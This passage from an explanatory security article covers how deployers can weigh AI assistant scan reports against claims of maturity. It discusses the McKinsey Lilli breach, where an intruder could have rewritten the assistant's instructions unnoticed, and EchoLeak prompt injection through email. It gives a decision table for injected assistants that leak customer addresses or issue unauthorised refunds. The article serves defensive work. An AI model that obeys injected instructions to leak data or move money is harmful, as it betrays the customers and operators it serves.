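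A scan of Lilli's chat would have missed this flaw. McKinsey could have fixed hundreds of biased or off-topic replies found by such a scan and still left the database open. The right test was a penetration test, but Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. ZAP, a free and widely used web scanner, also missed it when CodeWall tried it. Price has an obvious interest in saying so, and McKinsey's statement to The Stack does not address the point. If he is right, Lilli had a long record and had passed professional tests, yet an attacker who adapted to each error message got in for about $20 in computing costs.

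D'Angelo, a co-founder of the company behind the scanner Promptfoo, concludes that the incident was an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. That is a fair concession from someone who sells AI testing. But the AI did make the possible damage worse, because an intruder could have changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received by rewriting Lilli's instructions, without touching the program code. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but that depends on what a company chooses to log. The shop could store its system instructions where the public application can only read them, and send an alert whenever someone edits them.

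McKinsey's response is good evidence of governance. The company had a public policy for reporting flaws, and it replied and closed the open endpoints the day after CodeWall's email. Microsoft took far longer to address EchoLeak, but prompt injection has no complete fix and is a harder problem than a missing login requirement, which developers have known how to fix for decades.

### Questions for both sides

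A security team with a scan report on one side and a claim of maturity on the other can put questions to each. For the scan report:

- **What did the scan attack?** The answer should name the version and say whether the tools, filters and documents were present.
- **What is the worst confirmed failure, and what did it reach?** The vendor should supply the transcript and the record of tool calls. Without them, the finding is a lead to follow up.
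- **How many attempts came before that failure, and what did the attacker know?** An early leak to an attacker who knew nothing is the most worrying combination.
- **Could an outsider do the same?** The scanner may have been exempt from limits that would have stopped a customer.
- **Which routes did the scan leave out?** For Copilot the important one was email, and for Lilli it was the endpoints behind the chat.

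For the claim of maturity:

- **Which meaning does the company have in mind?** If the answer is a certificate, its scope should include this assistant with its current tools.
- **Who last tried to break the whole application, and what were they after?** The company should also know what has changed since then.
- **Which successful attack would the company have noticed?** A good answer describes a test of the monitoring.
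- **If the model obeyed an attacker completely, what could it do?** The company can answer this from the list of permissions, without any scan.
- **How long did the last serious finding take to repair?** A company that has never had one may not have looked.

If the shop has time for only one of these, it should ask what the model could do for an attacker. What the model can do limits the damage from any prompt injection, including those no scanner has tried. Asking this would not have helped McKinsey, where the attacker bypassed the model.

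### From evidence to action

The next table combines the answers. A failure is "serious" if, by criteria the company wrote down before the scan, it can harm a customer, expose data or cost the company more than it has agreed to risk.

| What tests show | What the company can show | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Only minor failures, in a test that included the tools | Code enforces the important limits, and someone reads the logs | Continue, and retest after changes |
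| A confirmed attack reaches data or money through one tool, or nobody has tested that tool | It can switch the tool off or narrow its permissions | Restrict permissions now |
| A confirmed serious failure, but existing limits contain the damage | A named person is responsible for the repair and has a date for it | Repair before adding users, tools or languages |
| A confirmed serious failure that nothing contains | It cannot restrict the assistant enough, or cannot tell whether someone is already exploiting the flaw | Withdraw until repaired and retested |

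The shop's findings fall in different rows. The shop can keep running the assistant even though it recommends a rival's kettle. The leaked address calls for restriction, so the shop should switch off the order-lookup tool until it checks who is asking. The unauthorised refund could cost up to $2,000 a day. If the shop has agreed to risk that much for a week, it can leave the refund tool running during the repair, but it should not launch the assistant in another country first. If it hasn't agreed to that risk, it should disable the refund tool.

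Deployers often object, rightly, that security teams overlook the disruption caused by withdrawing an assistant. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and each would take an employee five minutes, withdrawing it adds more than 8,000 hours of staff work a month. Customers would also wait longer for refunds they are owed. Restricting one tool usually removes most of the danger with far less disruption, so withdrawal makes sense mainly when the shop cannot separate the dangerous function from the rest.

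A certificate or a high maturity score can make a promised repair date more believable, especially if the company has met such dates before, but it should not move a system up the table by itself. An alarming headline from a scanner vendor should not move a system down until someone has confirmed a finding. If the vendor and the company still disagree about a failure, they can replay the attack together on a test copy and watch what the assistant does.
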